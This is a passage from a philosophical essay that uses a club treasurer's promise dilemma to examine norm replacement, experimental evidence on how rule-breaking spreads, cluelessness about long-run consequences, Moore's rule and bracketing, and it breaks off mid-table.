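The equivalence is less secure when a parent teaches one child and other parents teach something else. Suppose everyone in a town haggles, and people would be better off if all sellers named a fair price and stuck to it. A rule utilitarian might favour fixed prices, since general acceptance of that rule would have the best results. An act utilitarian with one daughter would teach her to haggle, because otherwise the other traders would take advantage of her. A school that taught every child in the town would have more reason to teach fixed prices, because its pupils would mostly trade with one another.

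People who agree about which norms to teach may also disagree about which acts are right. An act utilitarian can think that Mara's parents were right to teach her a plain rule about promises, that she was right to teach it to her daughter, and that she should send the money to the clinic this time. A rule utilitarian who accepts the first two judgements may reject the third. For the act utilitarian, the lesson affects the third judgement through the guilt and resentment that breaking the promise would now cause, and the repair it would require.

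### Replacing a bad norm

So far Mara has been breaking a norm that she might have to repair, but she could also try to replace it. Suppose the club's norm is that treasurers spend money on the promised purpose whatever happens, and Mara thinks it would be better to let them move the money after consulting the members. Suppose also that the new norm would do 6 more units of good each year, but the change would do 18 units of harm through resentment and 30 through the effort of teaching it. The club would make up those 48 units after eight years and be 72 units better off after twenty. The resentment and the teaching mostly happen once, while people benefit from a better norm every time they use it. Even a small improvement may therefore justify a good deal of upset if the norm comes up often and is likely to last.

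Breaking the old norm does not by itself introduce a new one. If Mara just sends the money, the members will resent it, she will have to repair the old norm, and the club will get none of the new norm's 6 units a year. Even if she also announces a new norm, her act should get credit only for how much it raises the chance that people adopt it. She might not need to break the old norm at all. Sidgwick thought that reformers have to act alone because common morality has no parliament, but the club has an annual meeting where she could propose the change. If a proposal there would cause only 3 units of resentment, the change would lose 33 units in total, and the yearly gain of 6 would make up for that in five and a half years.

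Anyone who agrees with Ross will object that a norm with better results may still permit wrong acts. A consequentialist can answer by asking which norm people would want others to follow if they did not know whether they would be a member who wanted a garden or a patient who needed the clinic. In that position, they could expect to do better under the more useful norm, so they have reason to hope that treasurers learn it, whatever they think a promise requires. This doesn't refute Ross, who could say that people may not teach others to do wrong, however much everybody would gain. But it puts some pressure on him to explain why the rest of us should be glad when a treasurer keeps a promise that leaves people worse off.

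A more practical objection is that reformers overrate their own norms. Suppose that if the change fails, the club is left with neither norm, as Sidgwick feared, and loses 4 units a year for twenty years, plus the 48 lost in attempting the change. The total loss is 128, compared with a gain of 72 if the change succeeds. With a chance *p* of success, the expected total is 72*p* − 128(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 64%. A reformer who puts the chance at 80% expects a gain of 32. If the chance is really 50%, the club should expect a loss of 28.

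Reformers can make this mistake without being vain or selfish, because the benefits of a successful norm are hard to see. In the society with ten acts, guilt prevents nine harmful acts, so people see only the remaining good act, done by someone who then feels bad. A reformer who considered only what is visible would abolish the guilt to save 6 units. With the effort of teaching already spent, this would take society from +22 to −107, a loss of 129.

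People who defend an old norm may be sure it is right partly because everyone around them follows it. Heyes cites a survey of adults in 30 European countries, who tended to rate questionable behaviour as more justifiable the more common they thought it was. The defenders' confidence is therefore weak evidence that the norm does any good.

A trial can help both sides if the club can limit it. Suppose the members let treasurers move money from one small fund for a year, at a cost of 8 units, and this would reliably show whether the new norm will work. If the chance of success is 50%, the club either gains 72 or goes back to the old norm, having lost only the cost of the trial. The expected total is 36 − 8, or +28, compared with a loss of 28 from changing everything at once.

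## How far does one act change other people's habits?

Mara left the last line of her sum blank because she did not know how her example would affect other people. To fill it in, she would have to estimate how many people would hear that she sent the garden money to the clinic, how much more likely each would then be to break a promise, and how long that change would last. Sidgwick worried about the force of example but had no figures for it, and Williams thought that utilitarians often claim such effects without good reason. Economists and psychologists have since run experiments that are relevant to both views.

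### Williams on precedent

In his half of Smart and Williams, Williams describes what he calls the precedent effect, people's tendency to feel that they may do whatever someone else has actually done. He thinks this is poor moral reasoning, but that people do reason this way. The strength of the effect depends on how public the act was and on the agent's standing. Williams says such considerations mattered to Sir Thomas More, the former Lord Chancellor who was executed after refusing Henry VIII's oath.

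He argues that a bad precedent can change a utilitarian verdict only if somebody is confused. Suppose sending the money would be best if it did not lead other people to do things that are not best. If their situation were just like Mara's, copying her would be best for them too, and her example would do no harm. So their situation must differ from hers in a relevant way that they have overlooked. For example, a volunteer who spends the raffle money on a new bicycle because Mara moved money around has failed to consider the patients.

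The harm still counts for Williams, but the estimate has to rest on how people are actually likely to respond.

The argument seems too strong, because people can also follow a bad example without misreading it. A dishonest volunteer who sees the members grumble at Mara and then re-elect her has correctly learned that the penalty is small. A resident who cleans the shared kitchen only because everybody else does may reasonably stop when the others stop. Neither thinks that the earlier breach justifies their own. The harm counts either way, but while Mara can clear up a confusion by explaining why her case was special, no explanation will help with a volunteer who has noticed that the club is lenient.

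Williams also complains that utilitarians accept flimsy evidence for remote effects when those effects favour the respectable answer. His example is the "standard fantasy" that a single lie weakens the world's disposition to tell the truth. People who say this would demand much better evidence for a remote effect that favoured lying. A utilitarian has no right to this double standard, because a presumption in favour of the conventional act would itself have to be justified by its results.

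Williams finds it implausible that the act in either of his own cases would set a precedent. Jim's situation is so extraordinary that it is hard to think who might copy him, and George is an obscure chemist in a field where most people have already made up their minds about weapons work. Mara is better placed to set an example because she holds an office, all the members know her, and many people, like her, look after other people's money.

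### What one breach does

Most experiments on this question give people a small reason to break a harmless rule and vary what they see others do. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) provides a baseline for how often people follow such a rule, from a series of experiments with 14,034 people. Participants moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line and lost money every second. On the way they met a red light, and the instructions stated that the rule was to wait until it turned green. Nobody enforced the rule, and waiting cost participants about half of what they could have earned, but 55–70% of them waited, depending on the version of the task.

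This willingness seems to be fairly stable. When other researchers gave the same people a similar task twice, a month apart, 60.8% kept the rule the first time and 62.2% the second. When Gächter and colleagues let participants watch others break the rule, rule-breaking spread but remained moderate.

*Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of how a single breach affects others. Its 7,033 American participants steered a circle up a Y-shaped path. One branch paid $1.00 and the other 50 cents, and the rule was to take the one that paid less. Before choosing, each participant watched seven earlier players face the same choice. In some conditions all seven had kept the rule, and in others one had broken it. Compliance was 60.2% when nobody broke the rule and 54.5% when one person did. So roughly one more person broke the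 rule for every 18 who saw the breach.

Engel (2021), in *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation*, found a smaller effect with 178 participants, mostly students in Bonn. They could earn money by moving up to 48 sliders, but the rule was to move no more than a stated number, which ranged from 5 to 41. Participants decided first alone and later in groups of six, where they said what they would do if anywhere from none to all five of the others broke the rule. Each additional rule-breaker made a participant about 2 percentage points more likely to break it.

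Participants who learned that one of the five others had broken the rule were still more likely to keep it than when they had decided alone. Even when all five had broken it, participants broke it only about as often as when alone, although they exceeded the limit by more. This helps to explain how norms survive occasional breaches, since news that most people comply encourages compliance more than news of one breach discourages it. Mara's breach would still do some harm, because she is choosing between a club in which every treasurer has kept her word and one in which a treasurer has not, so the 2 points still count against sending the money.

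Engel also asked 221 people what they would do in three everyday situations. Seeing one other car speeding made them about 11 percentage points less willing to obey a village speed limit, and seeing many made them a further 8 points less willing. One tax evader made almost no difference to what they said about declaring their own profits, but many evaders raised the evasion they predicted by 7 or 8 points. Almost nobody said they would leave rubbish in a national park, however much was already there. When the situations were analysed separately, only the result for speeding was statistically reliable, and all the results are people's predictions about themselves. Still, they suggest that other people's example matters least where a norm is already firm.

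### Pulling down and building up

A charity game supports Sidgwick's claim that it is easier to weaken a norm than to build one. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues ran the game with 842 students in Philadelphia for *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (2022). In each of 20 rounds, a student and a charity of the student's choice started with $10 each. The student could give some money to the charity, take some from it, or leave both amounts unchanged. Other participants had judged taking the least acceptable option, yet between 42% and 45% of students took money in the first round.

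When students could not see one another's choices, the amounts hardly changed over the remaining rounds. Donations fell by about 20% relative to that group when students could see the choices of one or three others. For every dollar that the others had taken in the previous round, a student left the charity about 24 cents worse off, but what the others had given had no detectable effect.

The decline came mostly from the generous students. Those who had given money in the first round worsened the charity's position by about $5 a round on average, while those who had taken money at the start barely changed. Some of this would have happened anyway, since generous students also gave about $1.30 less when they saw nothing. Still, a bad example can do the most damage among people who already behave well. In a further experiment, seeing others take also made people think taking was less unacceptable.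 If that happened in Mara's club, she would be weakening the norm as well as making people follow it less often.

Molleman, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, tested whether the size of a breach matters. They showed 750 Americans a light moving along a row of 100 squares and asked them to pick the square that had lit up most brightly. Squares further to the right paid more. Participants chose, saw one other person's choice, and chose again. On a scale from 0 (keeping the rule) to 1 (taking the best-paid square), the first choices averaged 0.34.

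| What the other person had done | Average change in the participant's choice |
|---|---|
| Kept the rule (about 0) | −0.01 |
| Broken it slightly (about 0.33) | +0.05 |
| Broken it completely (1) | +0.15 |

The good example had almost no effect, as in the charity game. A minor breach did about a third as much harm as a complete one, so on average there was no slippery slope. But people differed widely. Participants did not change their choice in 58% of trials, and about 31% of participants never did. In 4.4% of trials, participants who saw a minor breach or a similar example went further than the person they had watched.

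Molleman and colleagues used a computer simulation to explore how these rare escalations might affect a group. Each simulated person has a level of rule-breaking *r*, watches someone at level *X*, and moves to (1 − *s*)*r* + *sX*, where *s* is the strength of influence. If *s* is 0.2, someone at 0.1 who sees a person at 0.5 moves to 0.18. If *s* never exceeds 1, nobody can go beyond the worst conduct already present, so rule-breaking levels off. An escalator has an *s* above 1. With an *s* of 1.5, the same person would jump to 0.7, giving others a worse example to follow.

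With escalation at the observed rate of 4.4%, the simulated group moved from general compliance to general rule-breaking. When the researchers added people who always keep or always break the rule, in the proportions found in the experiment, the group settled at an intermediate level of compliance. The simulation assumes that people respond to the hundredth example as they did to the first, and that nobody complains, leaves or forgets. It therefore shows Mara what could happen to a group, but not how likely it is.

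### From one norm to another

Sidgwick also feared that breaking one rule encourages lawlessness in general. Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, tested this in a Berlin laboratory. One set of participants saw a marked die on a screen and had to report its number, knowing that they would receive the reported number in euros. Later participants each saw one stranger's report, either honest or inflated, and then did the same task or one of two others. In the dots task, they had to say which side of a screen had more dots, though the wrong answer often paid more. In the lights task, they lost money by waiting at red lights. Other people had rated the dots rule as more similar to the dice rule than the lights rule was.

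| Task after seeing the stranger's report | Participants | Rule-breaking after an honest report | Rule-breaking after an inflated report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 92 | 64% | 84% |
| Dots | 94 | 52% | 72% |
| Lights | 92 | 55% | 61% (not significant) |
| Lights, after a turn at the dice task | 95 | 61% | 79% |
| Lights, after a turn at the dice task that allowed only the honest answer | 67 | 71% | 71% |

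Dishonesty spread as strongly to the dots task as to the dice task, but hardly at all to the traffic lights. It spread to the lights only when people first had a chance to cheat at dice themselves. So Sidgwick's fear looks right for neighbouring norms, but for distant ones mainly when the onlooker has already broken a closer one. A volunteer who hears about the garden money may become more relaxed about petty cash, but she probably won't start parking in disabled bays. If she starts fiddling the petty cash, other rules may seem less important to her too.

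The 20-point effect in the dice task is more than three times the effect on the Y-shaped path. One likely reason is that the Berlin participants saw only one person, whereas those on the path saw one person break the rule and six keep it. Mara's club is more like the path, because its members have seen many people keep promises.

Goerg and colleagues then ran a field experiment in a university library with 99 workers who did not know they were being studied. Each received €30 to enter details of books into a database, working alone and unsupervised for two and a half hours. Beforehand, about half had spent 25 minutes collecting information from newspaper articles or biographies that described celebrities' alleged tax evasion, while the others had spent the time on neutral material. The researchers had left 20 pens on the desk, none of which were needed for the job.

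Among workers who had read the newspaper articles, 32% took at least one pen, compared with 4% of those who had entered book details instead. With the biographies, the figures were 25% and 0%. Work output was the same in all the groups. Separate participants had rated tax evasion as closer to theft than to slacking, so this pattern fits the laboratory results. But each group had only about 25 people, so the entire finding comes from 15 people who took pens. Nobody took more than three.

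Goerg and colleagues cite other field evidence, some of it about more serious offences. Gulino and Masera (2023) found that supermarket customers stole more after local corruption scandals, and Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) found that graffiti made littering and theft more common. Both studies are related to the "broken windows" theory that small signs of disorder lead to serious crime. That theory was partly inspired by a demonstration by the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, which Engel recounts. Zimbardo left a car with its bonnet open in Palo Alto, where nobody touched it for a week. He then broke one of its windows, and within hours other people had wrecked it. This illustrates what a single breach might do, but it involved only one car. Goerg and colleagues think the theory exaggerates, since in their own experiments the effect often did not extend to distant norms.

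### Visibility, status and closeness

An act can set an example only for people who learn about it. When choices in the charity game were hidden, taking money from charities was just as common at the start as when they were visible, but it did not spread. How many people hear about the clinic, and whether they also hear Mara's reasons, will therefore affect her total more than almost anything else.

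The evidence that status matters is thinner. A treasurer's breach may teach people more than an ordinary member's, because she is supposed to know the rules and because the club's response to her shows everyone what it will tolerate. The library workers read about famous people and the supermarket customers heard about politicians, so both studies are consistent with Williams's view that an agent's standing matters. But neither study shows that the same acts by unknown people would have had less influence. In the laboratory experiments, participants watched only anonymous people.

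Experiments on closeness have produced conflicting results. In one version of the charity game, students also learned whether the others in their group had known when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. With this slight sign of something in common, students followed both good and bad examples, and donations held up almost as well as when choices were hidden. Bicchieri and colleagues concluded that closeness can stop a norm from eroding, but noted that they had not tested whether any extra information would have had the same effect.

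Later studies have not confirmed this. In the experiment with the Y-shaped path, Bicchieri and colleagues grouped people by whether they saw a well-known photograph of a dress as blue and black or white and gold. This was enough to make people favour their own group when sharing money. But a breach by someone from the participant's own group lowered compliance by 8 points and a breach by an outsider lowered it by 5.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Molleman and colleagues grouped people by political party in the week before the 2024 presidential election, and found that bad examples had more effect when they came from the participant's own party. The gap between the effects of a fully bad example and a good one was about 0.22 when the other person supported the same party and 0.15 when they supported the opposing one. Good examples had little effect in either case.

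Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the rules, since taking money from a charity hurts someone and choosing the wrong square does not. In any case, a shared party or a shared ignorance of baseball is a poor proxy for having known someone for ten years. Mara's friends in the club will probably pay more attention to what she did than strangers would, but they also know more about her, so they may be more willing to believe it was an exception.

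The members' anger may limit the damage. If everyone who hears about the breach also hears how furious people were, they learn that the norm still has defenders. A breach that people condemn might even leave the norm stronger than before. Bicchieri and colleagues expected a similar effect when the one rule-breaker on the Y-shaped path was the only outsider in the group, because the breach would stand out and look worse. Instead, compliance fell from 62.6% to 57.1%. That is weak evidence against the idea, since the rule was morally neutral and nobody reproached the outsider. The library experiment is perhaps stronger evidence, because pen theft rose even though newspapers seldom report tax evasion approvingly.

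If condemnation does protect the norm, the two largest uncertain entries in Mara's sum move in opposite directions. Resentment would add to the reaction cost but reduce the habit effect. If the club forgave her at once, its members would suffer less now, but the norm might weaken more.

### From minutes to years

The experiments show that a single visible breach can change what people do next, but not that it changes their habits, since even the longest session, with the library workers, lasted only about three hours. The rules were mostly arbitrary, breaking them usually hurt nobody, and the people who broke them did so for their own benefit. Mara gains nothing by sending the money to the clinic, so members who copy her motives as well as her conduct may do less harm than people who copied a cheat.

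We can still work out what the experimental figures would imply if the effect lasted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 people hear about the breach, each is later tempted once to break a promise about other people's money, and each extra breach does 10 units of harm.

| Rise in each person's chance of a breach | Basis | Extra breaches | Habit effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | The example fades before the temptation comes | 0 | 0 |
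| 2 points | Engel's sliders | 0.6 | −6 |
| 6 points | The Y-shaped path | 1.8 | −18 |
| 20 points | The dice task | 6 | −60 |

Since sending the money was better by 14 units before counting habits, the verdict changes if the rise is more than about 4.7 points.

These figures leave out people who imitate the imitators. If each of the 1.8 extra breaches in the third row also became known to 30 people and had the same effect, the next round would contain 3.2 breaches and the tenth more than 350. Promise-breaking does not usually spread through residents' clubs in this way, although most clubs must have seen a broken promise at some point. So an ordinary breach must lead, on average, to fewer than one other. Most breaches stay private, many onlookers never imitate anyone, and the effect presumably fades.

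Let *k* be the number of breaches that Mara's act prompts directly, and *m* the number that each of those prompts in turn. If *m* is below 1 and stays the same from round to round, the total number of extra breaches is *k* + *km* + *km*² and so on, which comes to *k*/(1 − *m*). A treasurer's breach is more public than most, so *k* could be as high as 1.8 even if *m* is only 0.2. That would mean 2.25 extra breaches, a loss of 22.5 units. If *k* is 0.6, with the same *m*, the loss is 7.5 units.

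The dice figure is hard to defend for Mara, because club members have far more evidence about how others behave than one stranger's conduct. The claim that her act will have no effect is a little easier to defend, since nobody in these experiments had to wait a year before facing temptation. On this evidence, a loss of between zero and a little over 20 units seems reasonable, and a small gain is possible if the affair leads the club to adopt a clearer rule. The 14-unit loss that would change the verdict is well within that range.

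## What should an agent do when it cannot tell how its example will spread?

The experiments on rule-breaking suggested that Mara's example would cause a loss of at most a little over 20 units, but they are poor evidence about rarer and worse outcomes. Suppose that after the garden money affair the members gradually stop believing promises about club funds. Nobody pays into collections, volunteers help themselves to the petty cash, and the club takes years to recover. Suppose also that this collapse of trust would be a loss of 400 units.

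Ordinary imitation could cause a loss of that size if each breach prompted nearly one more. If two people copied Mara and each breach led on average to another 0.95, there would be 40 extra breaches. At 10 units of harm each, that is 400 units. Few clubs can be that fragile, but one whose members already half suspect the committee could come close, and it might show no sign of this until somebody broke a promise.

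### The break-even chance

For simplicity, suppose that Mara's example either has no effect or leads to a collapse. Before she counts any effect on habits, sending the money is better than planting the garden by 14 units. If the chance of a collapse is *p*, the expected advantage of sending the money is 14 − 400*p*, which is zero when *p* is 14/400, or 3.5%. Below that she should send the money, and above it she should keep her promise. If she leaves out everyone's reactions, as Williams thought a consistent utilitarian must, the initial advantage is 32 units and the break-even chance is 8%.

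| What Mara counts | Lead before habits | Break-even chance if a collapse costs 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reaction | 14 | 7% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| No reactions | 32 | 16% | 8% | 3.2% |

If a collapse would be a loss of 400 and every reaction counts, she should plant the garden when the chance of collapse is one in 25 and send the money when it is one in 35, but nobody in a residents' club can tell those two chances apart.

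Suppose that after thinking hard Mara can say only that the chance is between 1% and 10%. The total for sending the money is then between +10 and −26 if she counts reactions, and between +28 and −8 if she ignores them. Both ranges include positive and negative totals, so she has no verdict in either case, and settling whether resentment counts would not help her. The answer would matter if she could narrow the chance to, say, between 4% and 7%. She should then keep her promise if she counts reactions (−2 to −14) and break it if she doesn't (+16 to +4).

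The breach might also strengthen the norm, if the club responds by adopting a clearer rule. If this outcome is worth 100 units and has probability *q*, the total becomes 14 − 400*p* + 100*q*. Each four-point rise in *q* offsets a one-point rise in *p*, so a *q* of 10% raises the break-even chance of a collapse from 3.5% to 6%.

But Mara is unlikely to know *q* any better than *p*. If she can say only that it is between 0 and 20%, the total runs from −26 to +30. The new possibility has improved the best case without changing the worst, so she is no nearer to a decision. She also no longer knows whether the expected effect of her example is good or bad, whereas before she knew that it could only do harm and was unsure how much.

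### Cluelessness, simple and complex

Philosophers call an agent clueless when the agent has no reasonable basis for judging whether an act's overall results are better or worse than the alternative's. James Lenman turned this into an objection to consequentialism in a 2000 paper. *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout for an MIT ethics course, sets out the argument. Many serious acts affect who will be born, and many trivial acts lead to acts that do. Their effects therefore continue for generations, and the foreseeable ones are a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best actual results, we can hardly ever know whether a serious act is right. It would even be unclear whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since he clearly did, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

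Mara's choice has effects of this kind too. If the clinic hires a nurse with the money, the nurse may move to the town, marry there and have descendants who would not otherwise have existed. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts that effects like these are enormous, and rejects the hopes of some earlier philosophers that they die away or that the good and bad ones cancel out. The descendants do not become less important with time, and the sum of many independent random steps tends to move further from zero as the number of steps grows.

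These effects still make no difference to a consequentialist who ranks options by expected value. For every story in which sending the money leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which planting the garden does. Mara should give the two stories the same probability, so they cancel out when she compares her options. Greaves calls this kind of case simple cluelessness.

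The reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, by which we treat possibilities as equally likely when our evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected the principle, and in its unrestricted form it contradicts itself. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of one half, by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or one tenth, by listing ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, because without one nobody could learn anything from a medical trial. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, argues more modestly that we cannot prove that unforeseeable effects cancel out, but practical reasoning requires us to treat them as if they did.

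Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to think one act's hidden effects would tend to be better than another's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. In Greaves's example, a donor pays for mosquito nets that save children from malaria. More surviving children may mean a larger population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments differ in kind, so we cannot pair them off as we can the two stories about the dictator.

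Mara's ignorance about her example is of this kind, on a small scale. Bad examples tend to spread, and outrage may reaffirm a norm, but the two effects are not symmetrical. Nor is there a matching story in which the members lose faith in promises because she kept one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves thinks. If so, Mara would also have to worry about the nurse's descendants.

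### Settling on a best estimate

Orthodox decision theorists would tell Mara to choose a probability and act on it. People often use rough odds in this way to decide whether to change jobs or have an operation. If she settles on a 3% chance of collapse and ignores the chance of strengthening, sending the money is better by 2 units. If she settles on 5%, it is worse by 6. She will always reach a verdict, and it will respond properly to anything new she learns about the clinic or the members.

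Her evidence doesn't support 3% over 5%. Two treasurers with the same evidence and values could settle on different figures, and each would have to regard the other's opposite choice as equally reasonable.

Choosing the middle of the range is still arbitrary. Halfway between 1% and 10% is 5.5%, which makes sending the money worse by 8 units. But Mara could just as naturally describe the range as one chance in 100 to one chance in 10. The midpoint is then one chance in 55, or about 1.8%, which makes sending the money better by nearly 7 units. The same problem arose with the book covers, but here it determines what happens to the money.

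A treasurer who admires the clinic may also find the lower figure more natural. She could reduce this bias by asking someone with no interest in the outcome, but that person would be guessing too.

### Moore's rule

G. E. Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, thought that people in Mara's position should keep the norm without attempting an estimate. He accepted that breaking an established rule must sometimes be best, because no kind of act has the best results in every case, but he thought that "we can never know which those cases are". If keeping a rule is useful in the great majority of cases, he argued, any particular breach is probably wrong. Our judgement about a particular case is too unreliable to outweigh that probability, because we know little about effects or their value and are usually biased by wanting something the breach would bring.

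Invented figures can illustrate how strong this argument can be. Suppose that treasurers are tempted to break a promise 1,000 times, that breaking it is best in 20 of those cases, and that treasurers judge correctly 90% of the time. They will recognise 18 of the genuine exceptions, but they will also mistake 98 of the 980 ordinary cases for exceptions. So when a treasurer concludes that she has found an exception, she is right in 18 cases out of 116, or less than one in six.

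Moore also thought that even if someone can see clearly that breaking the rule is best this time, onlookers will notice what the act has in common with ordinary wrongdoing and overlook the circumstances that justified it. So if the example has any effect, it will encourage harmful breaches. This fits well with the experiments in which bad examples spread and good ones hardly did. Moore thought the agent is at risk too, because someone who has once approved of a generally wrong act will approve of it more easily the next time.

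He argued that penalties influence people more than examples do, so relaxing them for a justified exception will encourage unjustified ones. He concluded that it is good to punish a man for an act that was right in his case but is generally wrong, even if his example would have done no harm. By this reasoning, the club should reproach Mara even if sending the money was best. Her 15 units of resentment would then be a harm accepted partly to keep the next treasurer honest.

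Moore limited his advice to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. He thought it very doubtful whether one person does any good by abstaining from certain kinds of theft where they are common. If every previous treasurer had moved the club's money around as she pleased, nobody would rely on Mara's promise, and keeping it would be worth less.

Moore thought that people should probably conform even to bad customs, because the penalties for breaking them may be decisive and because an act's usefulness often depends on others doing the same. But he would not say they should always conform, since an example that weakens a bad custom does good. The couple who want to marry across a religious divide can therefore use their own judgement, though Moore believed that cases in which another rule would certainly be better are very rare.

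Moore argues for general rules by comparing how often people judge correctly, without considering how much is at stake. Suppose that each of the 98 mistaken breaches loses 10 units and each of the 18 justified ones gains 40. Treasurers who trust their own judgement then lose 980 and gain 720, so they would do better to keep every promise. If each justified breach gained 100, they would gain 1,800, and never breaking a promise would mean forgoing a net gain of 820. Someone who follows Moore's rule whatever the stakes will sometimes give up a great deal to be right more often.

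It is also unclear whose track record should count against Mara. Treasurers who are tempted by their own convenience probably judge badly. Those who would gain nothing and can see a large benefit to sick people may judge better, but there are far fewer of them, and nobody has recorded how often they are right. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, defends a milder version of Moore's advice, arguing that we have good statistical reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and so good reason to follow strategies based on them. A strategy can include exceptions, so Mara would still have to ask whether a good strategy would include hers.

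### When neither act is better

Another response is to use the whole range of probabilities. An agent whose evidence does not support one exact probability can have imprecise credences, meaning that a set of probabilities represents their beliefs. One act is then better than another only if its expected value is at least as high on every probability in the set and higher on at least one. With a chance of collapse between 1% and 10%, sending the money is better on some probabilities and worse on others, so neither of Mara's acts is better. They are not equally good either, but incomparable.

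Greaves compares three accounts of what an agent may do in this position:

- On the liberal account, an act is permissible unless some alternative does better on every probability. Mara may do either.
- On the restrictive account, an act is permissible only if no alternative does better on any probability. Both her options are forbidden.
- On the supervaluational account, it is neither true nor false that she may send the money, and the same goes for planting the garden.

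The liberal account fits most naturally with act consequentialism, since neither act has a better alternative. But it puts Mara in the position of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good piles of hay when it could sensibly have picked either. Greaves thinks a clueless agent's discomfort goes deeper than that of choosing between equally good options, and that the supervaluational account is the most promising explanation of it. On that account, Mara wants to act on what is permissible, and there is no settled fact about what is. This may describe her discomfort accurately, but it gives her even less help than the liberal account.

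Incomparable options also differ from equal ones when one of them improves. If two piles of hay are equally good, adding a handful to one makes it better. But if the clinic could do 5 more units of good than Mara thought, the total for sending the money would range from +15 to −21, and she still couldn't say which option was better. Sending the money would be better on every estimate only if her lead were above 40, and keeping the promise only if it were no more than 4. Between those points, even large improvements to the clinic's plans would make no difference to what she may do, which is hard to believe.

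The same reasoning may apply to ordinary choices. Greaves observes that people choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children also have good arguments on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Yet most decide without feeling lost. Either they are overlooking a problem, or these conditions do not explain why some choices leave people feeling clueless.

A treasurer who cannot compare two acts can look for a third. Suppose that explaining her plan to the members beforehand, and putting in writing that it will happen only once, would lower the total by 3 units but cut the chance of a collapse to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The total for sending the money with an explanation is then 11 − 100*p*, which runs from +10 when *p* is 1% to +1 when it is 10%. On every estimate, this is better than planting the garden and at least as good as sending the money without explaining,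 so Mara can act on it without knowing *p*. But she needs to be confident that the explanation would work that well. If it only halved the chance, the total would run from +9 to −9, and she would again be unable to tell whether sending the money was better than planting the garden.

### Bracketing

Many people feel that Mara should consider only the effects she can judge. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, try to turn this thought into a theory. Their main example is a donor choosing between a charity that provides mosquito nets and one that grants wishes to sick children. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of resources running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but could be almost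 anything if the donor pays for the nets.

Kollin and colleagues put the chance after a donation for nets between 30% and 80%, but this would make the wish at least as good for future generations on every estimate. The example works as they intend if the range starts at 20% instead. The nets then total between −60 and +30 and the wish totals 6, so neither is better overall. If the donor leaves out future generations, the nets are better, with a total of 10 against 1 for the wish.

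Kollin and colleagues offer two ways of deciding whom to leave out. In bottom-up bracketing, the agent considers people one at a time, sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which act is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, the agent looks for the largest groups of people whose combined welfare makes one act clearly at least as good as the other. If the same act is at least as good for every such group, the agent chooses it.

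To apply either method, Mara has to break down her total by who is affected. Suppose the clinic would give its patients 60 units and the garden would have given the club's current members 20, for a direct gain of 40. The current members lose the garden's 20 units and also bear the 18 units of reactions and the 8 of re-teaching. The habit effect falls on people who will rely on the club's promises in later years.

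| Whose welfare Mara counts | Effect of sending the money | Better act |
|---|---|---|
| Patients only | +60 | Send |
| The present club only | −46 | Keep |
| Later people only | −40 to +16 | Unclear |
| Patients and the present club | +14 | Send |
| Patients and later people | +20 to +76 | Send |
| The present club and later people | −86 to −30 | Keep |
| Everyone | −26 to +30 | Unclear |

For simplicity, each row treats a group as one person. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside the later people, because it is unclear which act is better for them. Under it, sending the money is better by 14 units. Top-down bracketing gives no verdict, because the largest groups with a clear answer are the three pairs, and one of them favours keeping the promise.

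The bottom-up answer depends on the chance that the breach will strengthen the norm. Without that chance, the effect on later people would run from −40 to −4. The breach would then clearly be bad for them, so Mara would have to count them, and she would have no verdict. Adding a modest chance of a good effect removes up to 40 units of expected harm from her sum. The bottom-up answer therefore seems to let her ignore a possible harm because she has become less sure that the breach can only be bad for later people.

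Top-down bracketing has a similar oddity. If Mara knew even less, so that the effect on later people could be anything from −70 to +50, neither pair that includes them would have a clear answer. Only the patients and the present club would be left, and she should send the money. Knowing less would therefore give her a verdict that she does not have now. She would lose that verdict again if she divided the later people into ten equal groups. The present club and nine of those groups would together lose between 1 and 109 units, and she could not add anybody else without making the answer unclear. This group favours keeping the promise, so the conflict returns. How finely to divide people up is a bookkeeping choice, and it should not decide what Mara does.

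### Dominated options and cycles

Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because bottom-up bracketing can recommend an act that is certain to do less good. In the next example, nobody has any idea how likely it is to rain.

| | Ann, Ben and Cal get, if it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1, 10 and 0 (total 11) | 1, 0 and 10 (total 11) |
| Option 2 | 0, 0 and 20 (total 20) | 0, 20 and 0 (total 20) |

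Option 2 does more good whatever the weather. But it is unclear which option is better for Ben and which is better for Cal, so an agent using bottom-up bracketing sets both of them aside and chooses option 1 for Ann's sake. An agent using top-down bracketing starts from the largest group, finds that option 2 is clearly better for the three together, and chooses it without considering smaller groups.

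Both versions can rank options in a circle. The following case involves two people, and nobody can say how likely trust is to hold.

| Option | Dev | Ella, if trust holds | Ella, if trust fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

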